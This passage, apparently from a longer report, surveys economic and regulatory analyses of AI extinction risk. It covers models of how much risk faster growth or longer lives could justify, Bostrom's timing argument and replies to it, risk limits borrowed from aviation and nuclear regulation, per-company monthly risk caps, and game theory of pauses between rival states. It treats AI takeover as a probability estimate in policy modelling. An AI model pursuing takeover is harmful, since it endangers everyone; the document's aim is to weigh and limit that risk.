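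The price put on avoiding a risk becomes less reliable as the risk grows. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may not have the $1 million that the same rate implies for a 1-in-10 risk. The price also reflects only what living people would pay for their own safety, so it leaves out everyone who might be born later.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

An earlier paper by Jones asks how large an extinction risk society should accept if AI would greatly raise incomes. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, begins with a deliberately simple case. Each year of running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10%, and each year carries a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as:

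yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, roughly 6 times the $40,000 or so that person consumes in a year. At a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss of life in the first year of AI is therefore equivalent to 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, while the gain is 10%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the loss would be 12%, and it would be best never to start.

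At the 1% risk, the multiple rises as people become richer each year, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. They should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. If the number is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, without limit. The multiple then reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total extinction risk has reached 33%. If the number is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total welfare can never pass a ceiling. People should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

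Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting for each of three benefits.

| Relative risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
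| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk of extinction. On Jones's figures, an average American already has six-sevenths of the welfare that any amount of consumption could provide, so more consumption can add little. Longer lives can add more. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, and extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra consumption does. People who would take a 4.9% risk of extinction for riches alone would take a 29% risk for riches and long lives.

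The model also implies that the poor will be more willing than the rich to gamble for higher incomes. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would find the first much worse. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting would reduce the risk. Houlden extended the model to cover pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), then found an error in the code and corrected it in August 2025. The corrected version favours a pause under some settings.

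Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at much lower limits. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of up to 40% after an AI takeover. They assume that explosive growth requires a takeover because human managers and politicians would otherwise slow the economy. Their preferred case has a risk aversion of 1.5, growth of 30% after the takeover, and a discount rate of 3%, meaning that welfare counts for 3% less with each year into the future. In that case, a hypothetical planner who cares only about human welfare would accept a takeover if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. (One passage in the April 2026 version gives 0.0028%, which contradicts the paper's own table and discussion.) If extinction were certain, the planner would accept a takeover only if extinction came at least 196 years later. If the danger kept growing as people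 consumed more, the planner would never accept.

The 0.28% limit is lower than even the superforecasters' median estimate in the 2022 tournament, which was 0.38% by 2100. But the limit depends heavily on how close people already are to the ceiling on welfare. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this puts people at 99.5% of the ceiling, so AI can add almost nothing. If people consumed 100 times the minimum, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%. This multiple also explains why the two papers disagree so widely at a risk aversion of 2, where Jones would accept a risk of 4.9% and Growiec and Prettner about 0.001%. The general finding that a ceiling on welfare makes people cautious is more reliable than any of these percentages.

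### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If someone is going to build advanced AI anyway, the remaining choice is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones's 2025 paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. The comparison suggests that people will give up a good deal to avoid risks smaller than many published estimates of the risk from AI, though Jones doesn't claim that Americans gave up the right amount.

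In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the effectiveness of the spending times the size of the risk times the value of a life. For a rough lower bound, he supposes that raising spending by 1% cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives a ratio of 1.8%.

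The full model needs more detailed assumptions. In the main case, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3%. Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of output a year and was at least 1% in almost two-thirds of the simulations. These figures ignore future generations. Counting one future generation, as large as today's population, raises the best share in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5%.

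In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Under the main case's other assumptions, a risk of 0.1% justifies no spending, and Jones's approximation puts the threshold for spending at about 0.3%. The median estimate of extinction risk by 2050 was 1.1% among the tournament's AI experts, which would justify a large programme, and 0.03% among the superforecasters, which would justify none unless the analysis also counts future generations.

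The effectiveness of spending is even harder to estimate. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) doubts that anyone knows how much risk a dollar removes, since many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones includes a number for effectiveness, but he chose it for illustration, and his model doesn't allow spending to increase risk. His results make a good case for spending much more if useful projects exist, but they can't show that such projects exist or that governments could find enough of them to absorb 15.8% of output.

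Growiec and Prettner estimate what share of consumption people would give up, every year and forever, to remove the risk completely. They use a risk aversion of 1, because at higher values people would give up nearly everything. People would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and at least 10% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. In the April 2026 version, the lowest figure for the second case is actually 12%, and it is 25% with growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%.

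The paper links this result to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts the risk of doom below 0.01%, and concludes that even the lowest expert estimates justify giving up a tenth of consumption. This overstates the case, because the two 1% risks apply only if an AI takeover has happened, and the paper's own illustration of LeCun's view puts the chance of a takeover at 0.5%. With his overall risk of 0.01%, and the same growth rate of 30% and discount rate of 3%, the formula gives about 0.2% of consumption, which is still more than $100 billion a year worldwide. Both figures are for eliminating the risk entirely, so they are upper limits on what people should pay for a programme that removes only part of it.

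### The deaths that a delay would allow

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about extinction from AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) nevertheless argues that people alive today may have good reason to accept a very high risk of it. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and an AI far more capable than humans might find ways to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without an operation, but whom the operation could kill immediately.

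His first calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying each year at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

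(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. The 50% chance of extinction that Geoffrey Irving estimates would therefore be acceptable, though the near-certainty that Eliezer Yudkowsky expresses might not be. The 97% threshold depends almost entirely on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the largest acceptable risk would be 33%.

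Waiting may make superintelligence safer, so Bostrom's more realistic models calculate when to launch it. As a simplified example, suppose that the risk today is 50%, that safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, and that each living person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, or an average of 40 years left. Waiting one year lowers the risk from 50% to 45%, which raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50% to 55%, a relative improvement of 10%. This outweighs the 2.5% of people who die that year, so the wait is worthwhile. Each further year brings a smaller improvement. After about nine years the risk is down to 19%, and another year of research would save no more people than would die during it. If the risk started at 5%, it would be best to launch at once.

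Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many cases he recommends moving quickly until the system is ready, then pausing briefly before full use, when developers may be able to learn the most about its safety. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

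The example may exaggerate the harm of waiting. Deaths of 170,000 a day amount to about 0.75% of the world's population a year, well below the example's 2.5%, because many people are young and face most of their risk decades from now. If the death rate stayed that low, the best delay in the example would be about 19 years. For people now alive, the best delay would be between 19 years and the example's original figure, because their death rate will rise as they age.

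The argument also assumes that only superintelligence can greatly extend life. If other medical research, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, let people live for centuries, they could wait for safer systems without losing much. Bostrom accepts that such progress could push the best launch date back considerably. So the case for hurrying depends partly on a forecast about medicine that has little to do with p(doom).

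The mathematician Olle Häggström raises other objections in his reply, *Full speed ahead!* He is alarmed that Bostrom considers only people alive now, after spending his career stressing the enormous number who might live in the future. He also expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Häggström argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent. The calculation might show that a gamble is in people's interests, but that would not give a company permission to take it for them.

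Bostrom chose the narrow focus deliberately. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that finding the best date overall would require weighing other important factors. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way of avoiding responsibility for what the paper encourages. But they make clear that the 97% is a result about one group's life expectancy, not Bostrom's verdict on whether to build superintelligence. Clark (2026) summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* under a headline saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

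Differences between private and common interests can be dangerous. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity, but people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques may then not make the world much safer, because such people could respond by launching AGI sooner.

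### The assumptions that move the answer most

The papers differ less on AI than on what people value. Each row in the table below changes only one assumption. The Bostrom rows use his comparison between building superintelligence now and never building it. The rows on discounting and future generations extend that comparison to cases his basic formula doesn't cover.

| Assumption | Change | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
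|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on welfare | Jones: risk aversion of 2 instead of 1.01, with growth of 10% | Falls from 35% to 4.9% |
| Longer lives | Jones: AI also halves the death rate, with a risk aversion of 2 | Rises from 4.9% to 29% |
| Discounting | Bostrom: each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before | Falls from 97% to 44% |
| Future generations | Bostrom: eight billion people go on living for another 100,000 years unless AI kills everyone | Falls from 97% to 1.3% |

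Counting future generations makes the largest difference. In that row, each person alive today stands to gain 1,360 years of life, but extinction would also destroy 100,000 years of future people's lives for every person alive today. If humanity could otherwise survive for a million years, waiting a century would give up only a ten-thousandth of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points.

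This result assumes that AI would do nothing for people born later. If it also doubled their lifespans, counting their welfare would increase the benefits of AI as well as the loss from extinction. In Jones's example, where the number of births is constant, someone who counts everyone's welfare equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double the length of every life. Concern for future generations therefore favours caution only if they could do nearly as well without AI, or if waiting would make AI safer without sacrificing its benefits.

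Discounting the future less can also raise or lower the largest acceptable risk. When Jones does this, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, and rises from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. A person who cares more about the distant future has more to lose from extinction, but also more to gain from anything that permanently improves life.

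### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet that God exists because the possible reward is infinite, however small the chance of winning it. Critics say that arguments about extinction work the same way, because if the loss L is large enough, even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs any ordinary cost. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks a tiny chance of an enormous benefit above the certainty of a large one.

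Bostrom wrote in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. That figure assumes a future with about ten thousand trillion lives. Häggström agrees with Bostrom that AI could cause human extinction, but he wrote in a 2016 book that he would be very uneasy if politicians treated this claim as a literal guide to policy. A government that did so could justify almost any sacrifice now. It would also have to choose between projects based on differences in probability far too small to measure.

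The usual reply is that the probabilities in dispute are not tiny. The median was 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey and 3% among the tournament's AI experts, and people buy insurance and wear seat belts against much smaller risks. The argument also doesn't depend on counting astronomical numbers of future people. Jones's case for spending 15.8% of output counts only people alive now. Unlike Pascal's argument, it has a cut-off, because it justifies no spending once the risk falls to 0.1%.

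This is a good defence of taking the overall risk seriously, but the rule at the start of this section depends on the risk reduction, which can be tiny even when the risk is not. Suppose a disclosure law would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. For 340 million Americans, that prevents an expected 3,400 deaths, worth $34 billion at the usual value per life. Governments use similar calculations to regulate air pollution, where tiny reductions in each person's risk add up to a fairly predictable number of lives saved. The disclosure law, however, has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. Someone who objects to fanaticism may therefore doubt it while approving a pollution rule that saves the same expected number of lives. The defence is also weaker against people with very low estimates, such as the superforecasters who put the chance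 of extinction by 2030 at one in a million.

Enormous stakes can justify recklessness as easily as caution. Jones finds that with a risk aversion of 1 or less, where welfare has no upper limit, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for the chance of infinite consumption. He calls this result unappealing and prefers models in which welfare has a limit. Someone who accepts a limit on the value of AI's benefits needs a reason not to limit the value of a vast future too. That second limit would stop tiny reductions in extinction risk from outweighing everything else.

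## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

A government can set a maximum acceptable risk in advance and forbid or slow down any activity that exceeds it, instead of weighing the costs and benefits of each risk. Aviation regulators, for example, set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure. The manufacturer of a new aircraft must show that its design stays below that limit, regardless of the benefits the aircraft would bring.

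The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose a new AI system carries a 2% risk of extinction and the limit is 1%. Someone who weighs costs against benefits might still approve the system if its benefits were large enough, but the limit would rule it out however large they were. A system with a 0.9% risk would pass the limit, even if a cheap safety measure could halve that risk. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), regulators should take benefits into account when they define a limit, even if they ignore them when they apply it. They can, for example, choose a looser limit for a more useful technology.

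The moral case for a limit rests on consent, which is also why Häggström objects to Bostrom's gamble. Nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) imagines an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never chose the risk. Few people would excuse the industry on the grounds that natural causes kill far more.

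However, requiring people's consent cannot mean allowing no risk at all. Drivers and power stations endanger strangers, and banning all such risks would make ordinary life impossible. A limit permits small risks and forbids large ones. People with diseases that AI might cure could object that they never consented to a delay either. A defender of limits can reply that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, a distinction that Bostrom's life-expectancy calculations leave out.

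### Limits in other fields

The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the US atomic bomb project, set an early limit on the risk of global catastrophe. Scientists on the project had considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had decided not to go ahead with the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

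Nobody knows where the number came from. The scientists' written analysis gives strong physical reasons why such a fire could not spread, but no probability. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, suggested to Kent that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. But as far as Kent knew, Compton never tried to correct Buck's account, so Compton may sincerely have regarded a risk of that size as the most the war effort could justify.

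Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have more systematic limits. In Britain, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a given member of the public is broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year and unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, whatever the cost of reducing it. Between the two figures, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics say this rule is vague and stifles innovation. For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing.

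According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, and only a few have carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. These limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, one British limit for transporting dangerous substances is a chance of one in a million a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in 100 billion. Existing practice therefore gives no single figure that a regulator could apply to AI.

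Regulators can't prohibit asteroids, so the rules for them use probabilities to trigger action. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. If that object is also larger than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years, space agencies should start planning a mission. Preparations on the ground begin when an object larger than 20 metres has a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years. In January 2025, the network issued a warning for the asteroid 2024 YR4 after its estimated chance of impact passed 1%. Further observations soon reduced that estimate almost to zero. These thresholds are much higher than the nuclear limits, partly because a warning requires few resources and an asteroid of this size would threaten a city rather than humanity.

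### Kent's argument for far stricter limits

Kent wrote his paper after a dispute about a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical particles that could set off a reaction and consume the Earth. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also used astronomical evidence, such as the Moon's survival of billions of years of similar natural collisions, to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One group's main bound, which it described as safe, was two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life.

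Kent multiplied this bound by the world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone should not have reassured anyone. The true risk may well have been zero, but Kent argued that someone who relies only on an upper bound should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were equal to it.

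Kent then worked out what limit would be consistent with British policy on nuclear waste. That policy required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Extinction would kill about a billion times as many, so the limit should be at least a billion times stricter, or 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He also roughly estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If ten billion people lived at any time, for a hundred years each, over the next billion years, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives, or ten million times as many as today. Counting them lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

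The Dutch limit on nuclear risk, which is already in use, gives a similar result. It becomes a hundred times stricter each time the number of deaths grows tenfold. The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million a year for one that kills a hundred. The formula was not designed for extinction, but for eight billion deaths it gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.

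Kent acknowledges that the calculation of 10⁻¹⁵ leaves out the benefits of taking the risk. This omission matters more for AI than for a collider, since advanced AI might save many lives. Some physicists favoured an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which is about one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an existing danger does not justify adding an avoidable one, and that people may be able to deflect asteroids.

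It also seems hard to show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be much greater than that. In the collider dispute, one of the groups withdrew its reassuring comments after Kent criticised them, and in 2015 Kent corrected a factor-of-two error in his own account of that group's figures. His procedural advice is easier to follow. He recommends agreeing on limits well before a risky experiment, and including experts with no stake in the experiment when checking whether it meets them.

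### Limits proposed for AI

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommend developing AI slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. They argue that the usual comparison with a new drug's side effects fails because AI endangers everyone and extinction is permanent. They add that, for anyone who gives weight to the far future, the loss from a delay would be very small compared with extinction.

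The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gives a far looser example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). It suggests that the US government could require each leading company to keep its existential risk below 1% per month. The table below converts the limits for global catastrophe into the same unit.

| Limit | Highest acceptable chance per year |
|---|---|
| Kent, counting future generations | 1 in 10²² |
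| Kent, counting only people alive now | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 1 in 10 million |
| AI Futures Project, for each company | 1 in 9 |

In about 44 minutes, a company at the 1% monthly cap would use up all the risk that Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a whole century. The limits differ mainly because Hendrycks and colleagues ask what risk would be small enough to accept, whereas the AI Futures Project asks what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. The AI Futures Project itself calls its figure "enormously high" compared with the FAA's limit for aircraft.

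The 1% comes from an illustrative calculation. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating programming to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75%, and supposes that regulation could reduce it to about 40%. A 40% risk spread over three companies and 18 months comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

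To check this, we need the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is 1% a month, the monthly chances of survival multiply, so the total risk over n months is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the continuous version, 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. For several companies with independent risks, n is the number of months times the number of companies.

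| Companies at the 1% monthly cap | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11.4% | 16.5% | 26.0% |
| Three | 30.4% | 41.9% | 59.5% |
| Five | 45.3% | 59.5% | 77.9% |

A cap that seems strict for one company can therefore allow a total risk of about 60% when five companies operate for 18 months. The total would be lower if the risks were not independent. If a shared flaw made every company's systems fail together or not at all, the total would be 16.5%, the same as for one company.

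The table also shows that the cap matches the 40% target only if development takes 18 months, even though the cap is meant to slow development down. If three companies took an extra year and stayed at the cap throughout, the total risk would be about 60%. Keeping it at 40% over 30 months would require a cap of about 0.57%. The AI Futures Project intends the 1% as an average and would set a higher maximum for the later, more dangerous months, which makes a separate limit on the total even more important.

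Slowing down can also satisfy a monthly cap without making anyone safer. Gan distinguishes between two dangers. The danger from using a model of a given capability builds up every month, while the danger from advancing to a stronger model depends on the size of the advance. Suppose an advance carries a 10% risk however long it takes. A company that makes the advance in one month breaks the 1% cap, while one that spreads it over a year complies, but both impose the same 10% risk. The slower company reduces the danger only if it uses the extra time to learn how to make the stronger model safe.

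How much disagreement about p(doom) matters depends on how strict the limit is. Under a limit of 0.001% per century, superforecasters and the more worried AI experts would both conclude that the risk is too high, because even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is hundreds of times higher than the limit. Under a limit of 1% a month, someone who shares the superforecasters' view would think the companies already comply, while someone who expects a 75% chance of takeover within 18 months would think the companies must cut their risk by more than half.

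### From a limit to a rule

A developer told to keep the risk below 1% a month still needs a way to turn that limit into decisions. Koessler and colleagues describe two. In direct use, a company estimates the risk before it trains or releases a model and compares the estimate with the limit. If the risk is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. In indirect use, the limit helps to set a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which the company must have particular protections in place. Companies can test a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate its chance of causing a disaster.

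The indirect method needs a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to the harm it could cause. In an invented example, a regulator allows an AI model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 10,000 people. Assessors expect 20 groups to attempt such an attack each year. If access to the model raised each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, the model would add about 0.2 percentage points, twice the limit. The capability threshold should therefore be an ability that raises each group's chance by 1 in 20,000. A company whose model exceeds this threshold could release it only with safeguards that bring the added risk back within the limit.

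The regulator would have to settle several details before such a limit meant anything. A limit that counts only harm within 12 months would miss a weapon that takes three years to build. The regulator must also decide whether to count only the risk that a model adds, and against what baseline. If each company may include its rivals' dangerous systems in the baseline, all of them can behave recklessly and still comply. The regulator would also need to take care when dividing a risk into parts. The FAA once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Capping each AI company's risk separately would set no combined limit, so the total allowed risk would rise with every new company.

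Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. They say a limit also lets a regulator treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and leaves companies free to find cheaper ways to reduce the risk. But because the estimates are so unreliable, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and treat risk limits as one consideration among several. Crossing a limit could, for example, oblige a company to notify its board or carry out further tests.

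Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley have tried to improve the estimates for cyberattacks. Their paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that many companies' cyber thresholds rest only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to actual harm. It proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain factors with arrows showing which factors affect others. Each factor's probabilities depend on the state of the factors pointing to it, and new evidence about one factor can change the probabilities of the rest.

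In a small invented network, suppose assessors think there is a 30% chance that a new model can run a phishing campaign, which tricks people into revealing passwords, without human help. They put the chance of severe losses within a year at 12% if it can and 2% if it cannot. The overall risk is 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2%, or 5%, which is below a limit of 6%. The model then passes a test that 90% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones would pass. This raises the chance that the model is capable to 66% and the overall risk to 8.6%. Because the risk is now above the limit, the company must add protections, even though nobody has observed any losses.

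Jackson and colleagues' case study of phishing examines factors such as convincing messages, personal targeting, automation and the defences that AI can provide. They offer the study as a demonstration and do not propose a definitive threshold. A network can represent how later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones, which avoids the error of multiplying probabilities as if they were independent. But experts must still supply many of the numbers. Phishing is also common enough to produce data, unlike an AI takeover.

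### What laws and codes require

Current rules call for companies to assess catastrophic risks but do not set a maximum acceptable probability. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They may define these thresholds by risk estimates, capabilities or other factors. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations pose a systemic risk, and it requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk. The Act's code of practice calls for developers to model and estimate such risks using "state of the art" methods. California's law SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but does not specify how unlikely one must be.

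Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that these rules largely leave the method of assessment undefined, and that experts do not agree on what the state of the art is. A company can therefore comply without showing that its risk is below any particular figure, and two companies can use methods that nobody can compare.

In other industries, such as nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and developers must show that their products are safe enough, according to the Centre for Future Generations report *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits, since the public bears much of the risk. The 166 experts surveyed in 2024 for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that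 neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

### When nobody can measure the risk

The main objection to a risk limit is that nobody can tell whether a developer is below it. AI developers cannot list every way a system might fail, and they have nothing comparable to the destructive component tests and millions of past flights that aircraft engineers can study. A track record would also take too long to become informative. A company with a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe has an 83% chance of getting through 18 months without one, compared with 99.8% for a company with a 0.01% monthly risk. Eighteen safe months would therefore hardly distinguish the two companies, although the first is a hundred times as dangerous.

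The AI Futures Project proposes giving outside assessors the same access as employees and taking a weighted average of their risk estimates. Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.01%, 0.5% and 4%. The average is 1.5%, so the company breaks a 1% cap. If the regulator used the median, 0.5%, the company would comply. Compliance could therefore depend more on who the assessors are and how their estimates are combined than on anything the company does. The group also notes that METR, an organisation that already assesses AI companies' risks, gives no numerical estimates in its risk report.

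Supporters of limits reply that uncertainty is the reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. If a company cannot show that its system is safe enough, it should not be allowed to proceed, just as a drug company cannot sell a medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe. The company knows most about its system and profits from it, so it should pay for the evidence. It must give convincing reasons why the risk is below the limit, but does not need to know the exact risk.

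This reply settles who loses when evidence is missing, but not how much evidence is enough. No existing method could provide enough evidence to show that a risk is below 0.001% per century, so a limit that low would amount to a halt until someone invents one. People who favour a halt may welcome that, but they should then defend it as a halt, with all its disadvantages. Under a looser limit, companies have a strong incentive to produce low estimates and can exploit the uncertainty to do so. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates themselves, or require companies to divide a risk into stages and have different outsiders assess each stage, so that no single assessor determines the final figure.

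The AI Futures Project warns that a government could also use a subjective risk assessment to punish a company it dislikes, which would be harder with a rule that applies equally to every company's computing power. The group considers a well-run risk cap the best form of regulation but would start with simpler rules, such as a temporary pause or a requirement to devote 70% of computing power to serving customers, because inspectors can check those without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

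## Pauses and risk limits when rivals keep building

A government can impose a pause or a risk limit only on the companies it controls. Suppose a government thinks that a race with a rival country to build superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the risk would fall to 5% if both countries paused. If it paused alone, the rival would keep building, so the risk might fall only to 18%, and the rival would probably win the race. The government could therefore use the same 20% estimate to argue for a joint pause and against pausing alone.

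A self-interested state should pause roughly when:

reduction in catastrophe risk × loss from catastrophe > reduction in its chance of winning × loss from a rival's victory

Suppose that pausing alone would cut the government's chance of winning from 50% to 10%. It would give up 40 percentage points to lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 points, so it should pause alone only if a catastrophe would be more than 20 times as bad as losing the race. A joint pause leaves its chance of winning at 50%, so only the delayed benefits of AI count against pausing. Once the rival has paused, the government could break the agreement. That would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 90% and the risk from 5% to 18%, so it should keep the agreement if a catastrophe would be more than about three times as bad as losing. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing the race should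 join a pause and keep to it, but should not pause alone.

### Four strategic situations

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) uses a more detailed version of this condition to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

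In their game, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that wins after pausing has none. A pausing state can still win, so a pause here is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. In that case, a C of 5 means that the drop from a safe loss to a catastrophe is five times the drop from a safe win to a safe loss.

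Roussel and colleagues find four situations that two rival states could face. In Preemption, both states race because each fears the other's victory more than it fears a catastrophe. In Trust, each state would pause if sure the other would, but race if it expected the other to race. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Safe Harmony, a joint pause is the only stable outcome.

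The table applies the paper's formulas to two equal states and to a pair in which the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. Both cases assume that the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the race.

| C | Two equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
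| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

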